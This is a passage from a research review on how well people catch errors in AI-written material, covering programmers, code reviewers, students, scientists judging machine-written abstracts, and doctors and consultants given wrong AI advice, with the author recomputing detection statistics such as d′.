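Kabir and colleagues then tested whether programmers would notice the errors. They recruited 11 students and one professional engineer, with three to eight years of programming experience, and chose eight of the questions. ChatGPT had answered five of these wrongly and three correctly. For each question, participants saw ChatGPT's answer and the accepted human answer in the same format and in random order, and rated both. They could search the web and run code, but could not use Stack Overflow or ChatGPT. Each participant had 20 minutes in total and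 got through about five questions.

Participants caught wrong answers 61% of the time. This figure is imprecise because the 12 participants rated only 56 of ChatGPT's answers between them, and some of those were correct. Kabir and colleagues do not report how often participants rejected correct answers, so readers cannot calculate d′.

The participants saw a human answer beside each of ChatGPT's, and four said they compared the two to see which made more sense. A programmer who asks only ChatGPT has no second answer to compare and may miss more errors.

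Ten of the 12 participants said they read through the answer looking for flaws in its reasoning, and seven looked up unfamiliar terms or read documentation. All 12 also ran some of the code from at least one answer. But Kabir and colleagues observed that participants often missed errors when checking would have meant running the code in a programming environment or working through long documentation.

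When asked why they had accepted wrong answers, seven participants mentioned ChatGPT's logical explanations and its thorough, easy-to-read solutions. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although the researchers found no significant relation between familiarity with a topic and overlooking errors. Two said they trusted the answers because they resembled human ones.

Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. Some liked its polite tone and orderly layout. One said, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something". But ten of the 12 named correctness as a main reason for their preferences, so they probably often mistook wrong answers for right ones.

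Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer only about 20 times, and 77% of those times the answer was wrong. But five of ChatGPT's eight answers were wrong, so anyone choosing among them without regard to correctness would have picked a wrong one about 63% of the time. The difference is about three answers, which is little evidence that participants found wrong answers more attractive than right ones, though the errors often failed to put them off. On average, participants rated the human answers as more correct, at 4.4 out of 5 against 3.2 for ChatGPT's.

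Participants correctly picked out ChatGPT's answer in 81% of the pairs, judging by its formal language, structure and length, and sometimes by strange errors. Suspecting that a machine had written an answer was evidently not enough to reveal its errors. OpenAI has long since replaced the model that had the 52% error rate, and a newer model would get many of these questions right. The change in the 39% figure is harder to predict, because the errors that newer models still make may be harder to see.

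### Experienced contractors and planted bugs

Kabir's participants had about four minutes per question, while the contractors in the main experiment by McAleese and colleagues took about 50 minutes per answer. The contractors came from the group whose ratings OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, and they reported a median of five years' Python experience. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4%.

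The researchers first paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into Python code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors then described each bug as if they had found it in a review. To keep the bugs from being too easy to find, contractors also checked that an AI reviewer missed each one in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers did not strictly enforce this rule.

Contractors then wrote reviews of the altered code without AI help, and others judged whether each review mentioned the planted bug. This test is stricter than Kabir's because a general feeling that the code was bad did not count as finding the bug.

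The human contractors caught far fewer of the planted bugs than AI reviewers did, including ordinary ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues show the human detection rate only in a chart. They think the main reason for the gap is that the contractors made fewer comments. They add that the contractors sometimes didn't know a particular Python library and that some of the bugs were very hard to see. They say some people could surely do better than the AI reviewers, but that these contractors were representative of those OpenAI used.

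Part of the gap seems to have come from the human reviewers' threshold for commenting rather than their ability to see errors. McAleese and colleagues found that reviews that make more claims are more likely to include the planted bug, but also more likely to include trivial complaints and problems that do not exist. The human reviewers missed more bugs, but their reviews contained many fewer of both.

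McAleese and colleagues also compared the planted bugs with a set of ChatGPT's own errors that contractors had spotted in earlier work. The planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to find. But the second set left out any errors the contractors had missed, so the rate at which people catch ordinary ChatGPT errors may lie between the rates for the two sets.

The researchers also looked at answers, most of them not code, that a first contractor had rated "flawless". A second contractor working without help rated these answers poorly only 6% of the time. The figure was 24% when an AI reviewer had pointed out a problem. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% comes only from answers that the AI reviewer had criticised, which were more likely to be faulty. Still, some "flawless" answers had serious errors that the first contractor had missed.

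### Code review by colleagues

In most software teams, a programmer proposes a change and a colleague reviews it before the team merges it into the main program. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, used the histories of 98 open-source projects to find bugs that this review had caught and bugs that it had missed. They identified the caught bugs from comments where a reviewer pointed out a problem that the programmer then fixed. To find the missed bugs, they started from later repairs and traced the faulty lines back to the change that introduced them.

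The two groups were about the same size, which suggests that reviewers catch roughly half of the bugs that people eventually find. The real share may be lower, because neither group includes bugs that nobody has ever reported. The ratio also depends partly on the researchers' choices, because they sampled and filtered the two groups differently. The changes go back to 2015, so people wrote much of the code, and the estimate is a baseline for ordinary review rather than a detection rate for AI-written code.

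Only 46% of these bugs were visible in the changed lines, and in two large projects belonging to a company, only 23% were. Finding the others required knowing the project, looking at other files or running the program. McAleese's contractors, by contrast, reviewed short pieces of code that did not depend on other files. Yang and colleagues cite older research showing that reviewers find it much harder to spot defects that depend on code elsewhere, and that they review large changes less effectively. Trębacz and colleagues expect AI to worsen these problems by producing more code than people can review thoroughly.

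Yang and colleagues also had AI agents review the same changes. The best agent listed 64% of the escaped bugs among its five most serious findings. Many of these bugs could therefore have been found during the original review, although the agent's training data may have included some of these public projects.

Human reviewers were better than the agents at catching maintainability problems, which make code hard to change later (odds ratio 2.70). They were worse at catching severe bugs (0.45) and bugs that make a program unreliable (0.59). The way the researchers collected the bugs may partly explain this. A reviewer can mention clumsy design in passing, but after the merge people mostly report bugs that cause them trouble. The data would then seldom include minor problems that reviewers missed but often include severe ones, which would make reviewers look worse at catching severe bugs than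 they are.

A controlled experiment avoids this difficulty because the researchers decide which bugs the code contains. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) inserted high-severity problems into programs and had expert developers review them. Some developers worked entirely by hand, and others started from a review written by a language model.

Developers who started from the automated review reported more low-severity problems, but they were no better at finding the inserted ones and saved no time. Yang and colleagues conclude that the automated reviews redirected the developers' attention, and report that the developers were no more confident in their work. The number of problems listed in the automated reviews ranged from none for a Python stopwatch to 14 for a Java maze generator.

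The automated review helped only with less important problems, so the number of comments alone would overstate its benefit. Tufano and colleagues suggest using automated reviews at the end of a manual review, so that they can add to what the developer has found without influencing where she looks.

### Students who knew the code was broken

The largest dataset on how people deal with faulty AI-written code comes from a 2025 beginners' course in C programming at the University of Auckland. Pădurean and colleagues analysed 2,636 sessions from 917 students. In each session, a student described a task in words, the AI model GPT-4o-mini wrote the program, and the student worked on it until it succeeded or they gave up.

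The system ran each program against hidden tests before showing it to the student. If the program failed, the student received it unchanged. If it passed, the system asked the same model for up to five versions with a realistic bug, and showed the student the first one that still compiled but failed the tests. If none of the five qualified, the student received the correct program.

The study measures what students do once they know about an error, so its figures are not detection rates. The instructions warned them that the model was likely to make mistakes and told them to read its code carefully. When they ran a faulty program, the system showed them a test the program had failed. None of the planted bugs were like the one in the leap year function, which a reasonable set of tests can miss.

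When students encountered a planted bug, they more often edited the code directly, and their next attempt was more likely to succeed. When the model's own program had failed, they more often rewrote their request, for example by adding an unusual case or clarifying a condition.

Part of this difference comes from the study's design. A planted bug was a small change to a program that had just passed every test, so there was usually one spot to repair. Asking the model again would normally produce another program with a planted bug, so editing was the main way to finish the task. When the model's own program failed, the request was often unclear, and changing a line or two might not have helped.

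In a questionnaire afterwards, students said the exercise was useful practice in understanding, reviewing and debugging code, and had made them more careful about checking. They answered immediately after a graded exercise in which nearly every program was faulty, so the habit may not last in ordinary work.

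## Scientists judging machine-written abstracts

A scientist who doubts an abstract, the short summary at the top of a research paper, has to go by its wording or find the paper and compare the two, whereas a programmer who doubts a piece of code can run it. Journal editors use abstracts when they first decide what to do with a submission, and reviewers often see little else before they agree to read the paper. Abstracts are short and follow a predictable pattern, so a language model can imitate them easily. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, researchers have repeatedly mixed real abstracts with machine-written ones and asked scientists to tell them apart.

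### Abstracts written from a title

Gao, Howard and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts*, ran an early experiment of this kind in December 2022. They took 50 new papers from five leading medical journals (*Nature Medicine*, *JAMA*, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the *BMJ* and the *Lancet*). For each paper, they gave ChatGPT the title, the journal's name and a link, and asked for an abstract in the journal's style. ChatGPT could not open web pages, and its training data stopped more than a year before the papers came out, so it had to make up the results. The researchers kept its first answer each time.

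The made-up numbers were plausible. When the real study had many patients, the invented one usually did too (a correlation of 0.76 on a logarithmic scale), because the model had learned that studies of high blood pressure are larger than studies of rare diseases. The model was worse at layout. Only eight of the 50 abstracts used the headings their journal requires.

Four members of the research team, all used to reading abstracts, then judged 25 each, labeling every one either "original" or "generated". They knew the set contained both kinds. For each paper, a coin flip decided which reviewer in a pair saw the real abstract and which saw the generated one, so no reviewer saw both versions.

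| | Reviewer says generated | Reviewer says original | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated abstracts | 34 | 16 | 50 |
| Real abstracts | 7 | 43 | 50 |

The reviewers recognised 68% of the generated abstracts and wrongly flagged 14% of the real ones. If "generated" is the signal, their sensitivity is

d′ = z(68%) − z(14%) ≈ 0.47 + 1.08 = 1.55

The reviewers did much better than guessing but were far from reliable. They leaned towards accepting an abstract as real (their decision threshold, c, was about 0.31), even though they knew that some were fake. Gao and colleagues instead took the seven wrongly flagged abstracts as a sign that the reviewers were highly sceptical. With only 50 generated abstracts, the true recognition rate could plausibly be between about 54% and 79%.

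The reviewers said the task was surprisingly difficult. They described the abstracts they suspected as vague, superficial and formulaic, and some checked details such as alternative spellings or whether the abstract gave a trial registration number. A free detection program did better, catching 86% of the generated abstracts and wrongly flagging 6% of the real ones at the cut-off that worked best on these abstracts. It gave similar scores to the generated abstracts that fooled the reviewers and those that didn't, so it was probably using different clues from theirs.

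### Recognising the author and noticing the invention

Gao's experiment scored reviewers on whether they could tell who had written each abstract, not on whether its results were true. But ChatGPT had no data, so it invented every result it reported, while the real abstracts described studies that people had carried out. The reviewers who took 16 generated abstracts for real therefore accepted 16 sets of invented results, a miss rate of 32%.

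A reviewer could also correctly identify a machine-written abstract without noticing anything false in it. Someone who rejected an abstract because the prose was vague would have given the same verdict whether its survival rate was exactly right or ten times too high. The reviewers saw only the abstracts, so they had little chance to check the results. But anyone can look up a trial's registration number in a public registry to see whether the trial exists. Gao and colleagues mention that reviewers noticed such numbers but not that anyone looked one up.

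They also acknowledge that a reader who had not been told about the generated abstracts might not have recognised them. A conversation experiment with only 21 participants suggests how much this could matter. People who knew their chat partner might be a machine were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for people who did not know, according to *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), a review of 30 recognition studies from 2025 and early 2026.

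### Orthopaedic surgeons and linguists

Makiev, Asimakidou and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on Distinguishing ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Orthopaedic Abstracts by Reviewers*, also gave ChatGPT only a topic and a request for "an accurate and scientific abstract", without any data. They mixed 11 of these abstracts with ten real ones from orthopaedic journals and removed any subheadings. Seven doctors read all 21: three orthopaedic residents, three professors of orthopaedics, and an experienced researcher from another field with an interest in statistics.

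The residents were right 35% of the time and the professors 32%. The professors recognised 7 of 33 machine-written abstracts (the paper's text misprints the 33 as 23) and mistook 17 of 30 real abstracts for machine-written ones. For the six orthopaedic doctors together, d′ is about −0.86. A negative value means the readers were responding to a real difference but interpreting it the wrong way round. But all six read the same 21 abstracts, so a few misleading ones could have lowered every score.

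The seventh doctor was right about 16 of the 21. Someone guessing would do that well only about once in 75 attempts. The residents had looked mainly at repetitive language, and the professors at the general context and whether the conclusion could apply in practice. The seventh doctor looked at the statistics. If an abstract presented them with mistakes, he concluded that a person had written it, and if they looked flawless, he suspected ChatGPT. He is only one reader, but his method shows how different recognising the author can be from finding errors, because he counted errors in an abstract's favour.

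In *Can linguists distinguish between ChatGPT/AI and human writing?*, Casal and Kessler (2023) tested 72 editorial board members of leading journals in applied linguistics, which includes language teaching and second-language writing. Each read four abstracts from a pool of four real ones and four written by GPT-4 in March 2023. For each GPT-4 abstract, the researchers had the model summarise each section of a published paper and then write an abstract from those summaries.

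The linguists correctly identified 34% of the machine-written abstracts and 44% of the human ones. Casal and Kessler counted "not sure" as a wrong answer, so scores below 50% don't show that the linguists did worse than guessing. Readers can't calculate a false alarm rate or d′ without knowing how many participants chose "not sure". None of the 72 linguists identified all four abstracts correctly, although about four or five would have done so by tossing a coin.

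Seven of the linguists explained their decisions in interviews. They most often cited coherence, taking texts that flowed well to be human and those with awkward connections to be machine-written. Judgments based on coherence were right two times out of nine. Judgments based on how specific the details were, a clue Gao's reviewers had also used, were right two times out of seven. GPT-4 had written an abstract that one linguist praised for seeming to show its author's individual style. Only judgments based on sentence-level writing quality were right more than half the time, at three out of five. These counts are too small to rank the clues, but they don't support the idea that smooth, coherent writing is a mark of human authorship.

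### Abstracts written from the full paper

A model can write an accurate abstract when it has the whole paper. In *Comparisons of Quality, Correctness, and Similarity Between ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Abstracts*, Cheng, Tsai and colleagues (2023) took 30 basic research papers, ten each from *Nature*, *Genome Biology* and *Biological Psychiatry*. They removed the abstracts and had ChatPDF, a tool built on GPT-3.5, write new ones from the rest of each paper. Eight scientists with 16 to 29 years of research experience read the full papers and then tried to identify the machine-written abstracts.

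The experts were right in 224 of 240 judgments (93%). The rate was 100% for *Nature*, whose abstracts are a single paragraph, and 84% for *Biological Psychiatry*, whose abstracts have four headings. Without headings, the model wrote mostly about the background and the conclusion. With headings, it had to cover methods and results, but it still gave the results fewer words than the original abstracts did (an average of 59 against 85 in the four-heading format). The experts had just read the papers, so they were well placed to notice what was missing.

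The form of the question probably helped the experts too. Each expert made one judgment per paper, 240 in all, but rated the quality of both abstracts. This suggests that they were choosing between two versions of the same abstract, which is easier than judging one alone. The reviewers in Gao's experiment judged 77% of single abstracts correctly, with a d′ of 1.55. By the standard formula for choices between two items, reviewers with that d′ would pick out the machine's version about 86% of the time.

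Only three of the 30 machine-written abstracts drew a wrong conclusion, so when an expert correctly said "ChatGPT", the conclusion was nearly always sound. The high recognition rate is therefore very weak evidence of how well the experts would catch a wrong conclusion. The experts did check the conclusions, but only after they had learned which abstracts were machine-written. Cheng and colleagues compare these results with their earlier experiment on psychiatry papers, in which more of the conclusions were wrong (30%) and reviewers recognised fewer of the abstracts (78%).

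In *Can ChatGPT assist authors with abstract writing in medical journals?*, Hwang, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write abstracts from the full reports of 62 clinical trials. Assessors who didn't know who had written each abstract checked it for errors against the report. GPT-3.5's abstracts contained an average of 0.03 invented items, or about two in the whole set. GPT-4's contained an average of 1.13, but most of those seem to come from four abstracts that described a different study.

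The more common fault was omission. Two-thirds of the original abstracts reported the treatment's harmful effects adequately, compared with 15% of GPT-3.5's. Assessors still chose GPT-3.5's version as the most readable of the three 62% of the time. Someone who reads only the abstract can't tell that it leaves out side effects listed in the paper.

### Newer models

Most of these experiments used models from 2022 and 2023. Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence without consensus?*, repeated the comparison with versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini on sale in April 2026. They removed the titles, author names and abstracts from 15 urology papers and asked each model to write an abstract from the rest, using only findings in the text. Eight urologists, seven of them still in training, each read all 60 abstracts, 15 original and 45 written by the models.

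The reviewers recognised 49% of the machine-written abstracts and 62% of the human-written ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.3. They recognised 57% of the abstracts by GPT-5.5, 51% of those by Gemini 3 Flash and 40% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6. They called Claude's abstracts human almost as often as the human-written ones (60% against 62%), so d′ for Claude is close to zero. Reviewers who felt sure were right no more often than the others, and reviewers did not agree on which abstracts looked suspicious.

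The urologists said generic wording and a lack of clinical detail made them suspicious. Yet they most often recognised GPT's abstracts, which contained about twice as many numbers as any other group's. Hack and colleagues suggest that so many figures may have seemed mechanical. They also asked how credible each abstract seemed and found no significant difference between the human abstracts and those of any model. They did not test whether the abstracts were accurate, so high credibility ratings may well have been deserved.

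| Study | Model | What the model was given | Judges | Machine abstracts recognised | Human abstracts recognised | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | ChatGPT, December 2022 | Title and journal | 4 biomedical researchers | 68% | 86% | 1.55 |
| Makiev and colleagues | ChatGPT, May 2023 | Topic | 6 orthopaedic doctors | 26% | 42% | −0.86 |
| Casal and Kessler | GPT-4, March 2023 | Its own summaries of the paper | 72 linguists | 34% | 44% | Unknown |
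| Cheng and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Full paper | 8 senior scientists | 93% overall | 93% overall | Not comparable |
| Hack and colleagues | Three models, April 2026 | Full paper | 8 urologists | 49% | 62% | 0.30 |

No single feature of the experiments explains why their results differ so much. Cheng's scientists and Hack's urologists both judged abstracts that a model had written from the full paper, but the scientists were right 93% of the time and the urologists a little over half the time. The models were about three years apart, but Cheng's scientists had also read the papers, and Hack's urologists had not. Gao's reviewers and Makiev's surgeons both judged abstracts with invented results, written by versions of ChatGPT five months apart, but the reviewers did fairly well and the surgeons did worse than chance. Makiev's team had removed the subheadings, and Gao's team had chosen reviewers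 from among its own members. With four or eight judges in a study, the choice of judges alone could explain much of the difference.

Longer texts don't reliably help readers spot machine writing. In *ChatGPT and scientific papers in veterinary neurology*, 13 experts did better once they could also see the introduction and reference list, correctly identifying about two texts in three. Models at that time often invented references. But Ramos lists a 2026 study in which 20 experienced surgeons read full manuscripts of about 2,500 words and were right only 54% of the time.

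### People who write with language models

Ramos concludes that people are generally unreliable at recognising AI-generated content. Of the 24 results for text in his review, only two were clearly above chance. But his method makes it hard for a result to meet that standard, because he calculated the margin of error from the number of judges and ignored how many texts each had read. A study in which eight people were right 75% of the time would count as compatible with guessing, and one in which two raters recognised 97% and 99% of machine-written application statements did.

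An average can also hide a few people who are very good at the task. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked freelancers to read non-fiction articles from American newspapers and magazines, mixed with machine-written articles on the same subjects. In the first batch of 60, four people who rarely or never wrote with language models recognised 57% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones, for a d′ of about 0.1. Five people who often used the models for editing, copywriting or creative writing recognised 93% and wrongly flagged about 4%, for a d′ above 3. The first group was nearly as confident as the second, with average ratings of 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5.

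Russell and colleagues then gave the five frequent users four more batches. Some of the articles came from models the users had little or no experience with, and others from a model told to disguise its writing using a list of giveaways the five had supplied. The majority verdict of the five was wrong on only one of 300 articles. Individuals were less reliable. One caught 93% of the paraphrased GPT-4o articles but only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, a newer model whose contractions and slang this reader took as signs of a human writer. The same reader caught none of the disguised articles.

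The five had received no training and no feedback on their answers. Formal training seems to have helped much less in other experiments. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites work with GPT-3 text in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%. Regular use may teach people the habits of particular models, though people with an eye for style may also be more likely to take up writing with AI. Russell and colleagues had good reason to expect strong results from their later recruits, because they had chosen people with backgrounds similar to that of their best early performer.

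The five readers relied most on vocabulary, such as "vibrant" and "crucial", and on sentence patterns. One also noticed the names of people in the articles, which was a useful clue because about two-thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet featured an Emily or a Sarah. None of these clues is a factual error. Russell and colleagues did not study factual accuracy because their readers did not seem to rely on it much. Their paper makes no claim about scientific papers, and nobody knows yet whether such readers would do as well on abstracts, where human authors also follow a formula.

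### Recognition as a test for errors

An editor who could recognise machine-written abstracts perfectly and rejected them all would have caught every false result in Gao's experiment. But scientists now also use models to summarise genuine studies. Suppose an editor receives 200 abstracts, 100 written by people and 100 by a model working mostly from real data. If ten of the model's abstracts and five of the human ones report a wrong result, rejecting every machine-written abstract would catch ten of the 15 wrong results but also reject 90 accurate abstracts.

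The editor rejects 100 abstracts, 90 of which are correct, and accepts the five wrong ones that people wrote. She recognises machine-written abstracts perfectly, but as a test for errors this has a detection rate of 67% and a false alarm rate of 49%, so d′ is less than 0.5. She would do better to ignore style and check a sample of the results against the papers.

Studies of other kinds of text also show that people can do well at recognising machine-written text and poorly at catching errors, or the reverse. In Kabir's study, programmers usually recognised ChatGPT's answers but still accepted many of the wrong ones. In Spitale's, participants caught most of the false tweets but couldn't tell GPT-3's tweets from human ones.

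Suspecting that a machine wrote a text can also affect how people judge it. Hack and colleagues describe an essay contest run by the medical journal *Stroke*, in which reviewers were right about authorship half of the time. They rated the machine-written essays higher for composition, but marked down essays they believed a machine had written. Since their guesses were no better than chance, some of the essays they penalised were probably written by people.

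## Doctors and consultants given wrong AI advice

The scientists who judged abstracts only had to give a verdict, but professionals who use AI text at work have to decide what to do. A doctor who opens an AI-drafted reply has to send the patient something, a consultant with a chatbot's analysis has to recommend something to a client, and a lawyer who drafts a brief with a chatbot has to file something. To study such situations, researchers give professionals AI text with known errors, ask them to do their ordinary work, and look at what they decide.

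These results are harder to interpret than an ordinary detection rate. As with finished programs, a correct reply doesn't prove that the doctor noticed an error in the draft, because she may have ignored the draft and written her own. She may also notice that the AI's diagnosis differs from hers and conclude that she is mistaken. Deferring to the AI isn't always automation bias, since a model that is usually right may well be right when the two disagree. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, traces the idea of automation bias to aviation research. It also describes an experiment in which radiologists at every level of experience read breast X-rays much less accurately when given a wrong rating that they believed came from an AI.

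### Replies that doctors sent to patients

Some hospitals use language models to draft doctors' replies to the messages patients send through the hospital's website. In a study published in 2025, researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory asked 20 primary-care doctors around Baltimore and Washington to review and edit 18 such drafts. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* summarises the results.

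Four of the 18 drafts contained serious errors. One misspelled the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice about Covid vaccination, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can be fatal without prompt treatment.

At least 65% of the 20 doctors missed each error. Five flagged the mistake about the child, and only one caught and corrected all four errors. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts without any edits.

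At least 13 doctors missed each error, but no more than nine sent any one faulty draft unchanged, so at least four doctors per error must have edited the draft and left the error in. The students in Sandoval's study similarly changed a variable name in a Codex suggestion but kept the bug. A doctor who improves the wording of a reply has evidently read it, but may not have considered whether the child needs to go to hospital.

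Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. The researchers suggest the doctors may have become less watchful because most of the drafts were fine. Medical Economics doesn't report how often the doctors made correct drafts worse.

Doctors may use drafts differently in their real work than in the simulation. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the computer records of 75 health professionals at a large New York health system between October 2023 and August 2024. They used 19.4% of the drafts. If they tended to discard the bad ones, fewer errors would reach patients than the simulation suggests. But they may have discarded drafts for other reasons, such as tone or length, and the usage figure doesn't distinguish those reasons from errors.

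### Diagnoses with ChatGPT's recommendations

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes another experiment, a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Researchers recruited 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered what language models can do, how to write requests to them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

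Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients from short written descriptions, called vignettes. They could use their normal reference sources and, if they wished, look at ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each patient. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They gave credit for the list of possible diseases, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group given sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and the group given partly wrong ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound recommendations and 76.1% with partly wrong ones.

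These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because they include three vignettes for which the advice was sound for both groups. If the groups did equally well on those three, the unadjusted gap of about 14 points in first-choice diagnoses would be about 29 points on the three vignettes with errors. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in either group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect was probably larger still among doctors who read the errors.

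The groups may have scored differently on the other three, though. A doctor who caught a mistake in one recommendation may have distrusted the next one, which was sound, and lost marks. In that case, part of the gap would come from distrust of correct advice.

The course did not protect the doctors from wrong recommendations, but they might have done worse without it. All 44 had taken it, so the trial can't show how much it helped.

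*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a similar trial with 72 trained doctors and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations again contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, beside each recommendation, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher, although the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

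The three models did part of the checking, so the gain is weak evidence of how well the doctors could detect errors on their own. The traffic light may also work less well outside the trial. The researchers had planted the errors, so there was no particular reason to expect other models to make the same ones. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, models trained on similar text may make it too, and doctors would then see a reassuring light beside a wrong diagnosis.

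### A business case that GPT-4 got wrong

Researchers including Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and Ethan Mollick ran a much larger experiment in May and June 2023 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). They randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a brief overview of how to write good requests. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) describes the study.

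About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe, a task GPT-4 could do well. The others had up to an hour to advise the chief executive of a company in a case study on which of its three brands to invest in. They had a spreadsheet of financial results and notes from interviews with company insiders. Details in the interviews led to a different conclusion from the spreadsheet, which seemed to contain everything they needed. GPT-4 processed the figures correctly but missed those details.

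The researchers chose this case because people could solve it but GPT-4 would give a "wrong, but convincing, answer," Mollick writes in *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*, on his site One Useful Thing. He adds that such a task was hard to find.

Consultants without AI chose the right brand 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with GPT-4 and 60% for those who had also received the overview. The consultants had good reason to be careful, because the top 20% received special recognition, and the committee that oversees their careers and performance evaluations learned of it.

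Harvard Business School attributes the lower scores to over-reliance on GPT-4's analysis. Consultants with GPT-4 finished the brand case 18% faster than the control group, and those with the overview finished 30% faster. These times fit that explanation, because the consultants may have saved some of the time by reading the interviews less closely.

The overview may have made things worse by encouraging copying. In the shoe task, consultants who had received it copied more of GPT-4's text into their answers, and those who copied more tended to get better marks. The same habit would have hurt them in the brand case. The difference between the two GPT-4 groups was significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%. The overview taught people how to get more out of the model, so its effect doesn't show that training people to check answers would fail.

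Graders also scored the quality of each recommendation on a ten-point scale, separately from whether the brand was right. Consultants with GPT-4 scored about one point higher than the control group, and those who also had the overview scored about one and a half points higher. The GPT-4 groups scored higher on both right and wrong recommendations. A manager would therefore have seen a more polished argument in a wrong memo from these groups than in one from the control group.

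Between 60% and 71% of the consultants using GPT-4 still chose the right brand, but some may have done so without noticing a mistake. They may have worked out the answer themselves first or told GPT-4 to look at the interviews.

The experiment doesn't show how often AI misleads consultants either, because its evidence of harm comes from a single case that the researchers selected. A newer model might solve that case. In the shoe task, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. They had no obvious way to tell that GPT-4 would be good at this task and bad at the other.

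### What a control group without AI adds

In the BCG experiment, 15.5% of the consultants without AI also chose the wrong brand. This suggests that about 15 percentage points of the 40% error rate among consultants given GPT-4 and the overview would have occurred without the model.

If GPT-4 helped nobody who would have chosen the wrong brand alone, comparison with the control group suggests that it misled about 16% of the consultants who would otherwise have been right, and about 29% of those who had received the overview.

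Unaided performance can be much lower than it was at BCG. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) studied treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The AI model gave good advice overall but did worse on complex cases. Each doctor decided how to treat four to six complex cases and saw the AI's advice on all but one, chosen at random. Most of the doctors were highly experienced, but without advice they chose the best treatment in only 47.1% of decisions (106 of 225). If doctors had been right half of the time with the advice, they would have seemed badly misled to anyone who didn't know the unaided figure.

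The trial in Pakistan had no group without AI. Its control group saw sound recommendations, so the gap between the groups combines the harm from wrong advice with the lost benefit of right advice. If sound recommendations had raised the control group's score by ten points, for example, the wrong ones would have lowered scores only slightly compared with having no AI.

Other trials disagree about how much doctors gain from a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed vignettes with or without a model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

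In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, standard advice from a model raised doctors' accuracy on radiology cases by five points, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 11.8. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a more recent trial in which doctors did better with AI whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Losing the AI's help could therefore explain little or much of the gap in Pakistan.

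The MedStar experiment also had no group of doctors who wrote their own replies. Such doctors would not have copied a misspelled medicine name from a draft, but some might have given the old vaccination advice from memory or mistaken the child's illness for a stomach bug.

### Advice that came with sources

Results so far are mixed on whether professionals catch more errors when they can see the evidence for the AI's advice. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

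In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested citations with CORA, a system they built that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers questions with links to its sources. The version they gave to doctors used Meta's Llama 4 Scout model.

Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions on their own. After each question, they saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could then change their own answer. This allowed a comparison of each doctor's answers before and after seeing CORA's.

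Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Readers can also use the paper's counts to separate the questions CORA answered correctly from those it got wrong.

| | Decisions | Doctors right before seeing CORA's answer | Doctors right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| CORA wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

When CORA was wrong, the doctors' accuracy fell from 52% to 34%. They had initially been right in 48 of these 92 decisions, and they kept the right answer in 31 of those 48 (65%). They corrected none of the 44 answers they had initially got wrong.

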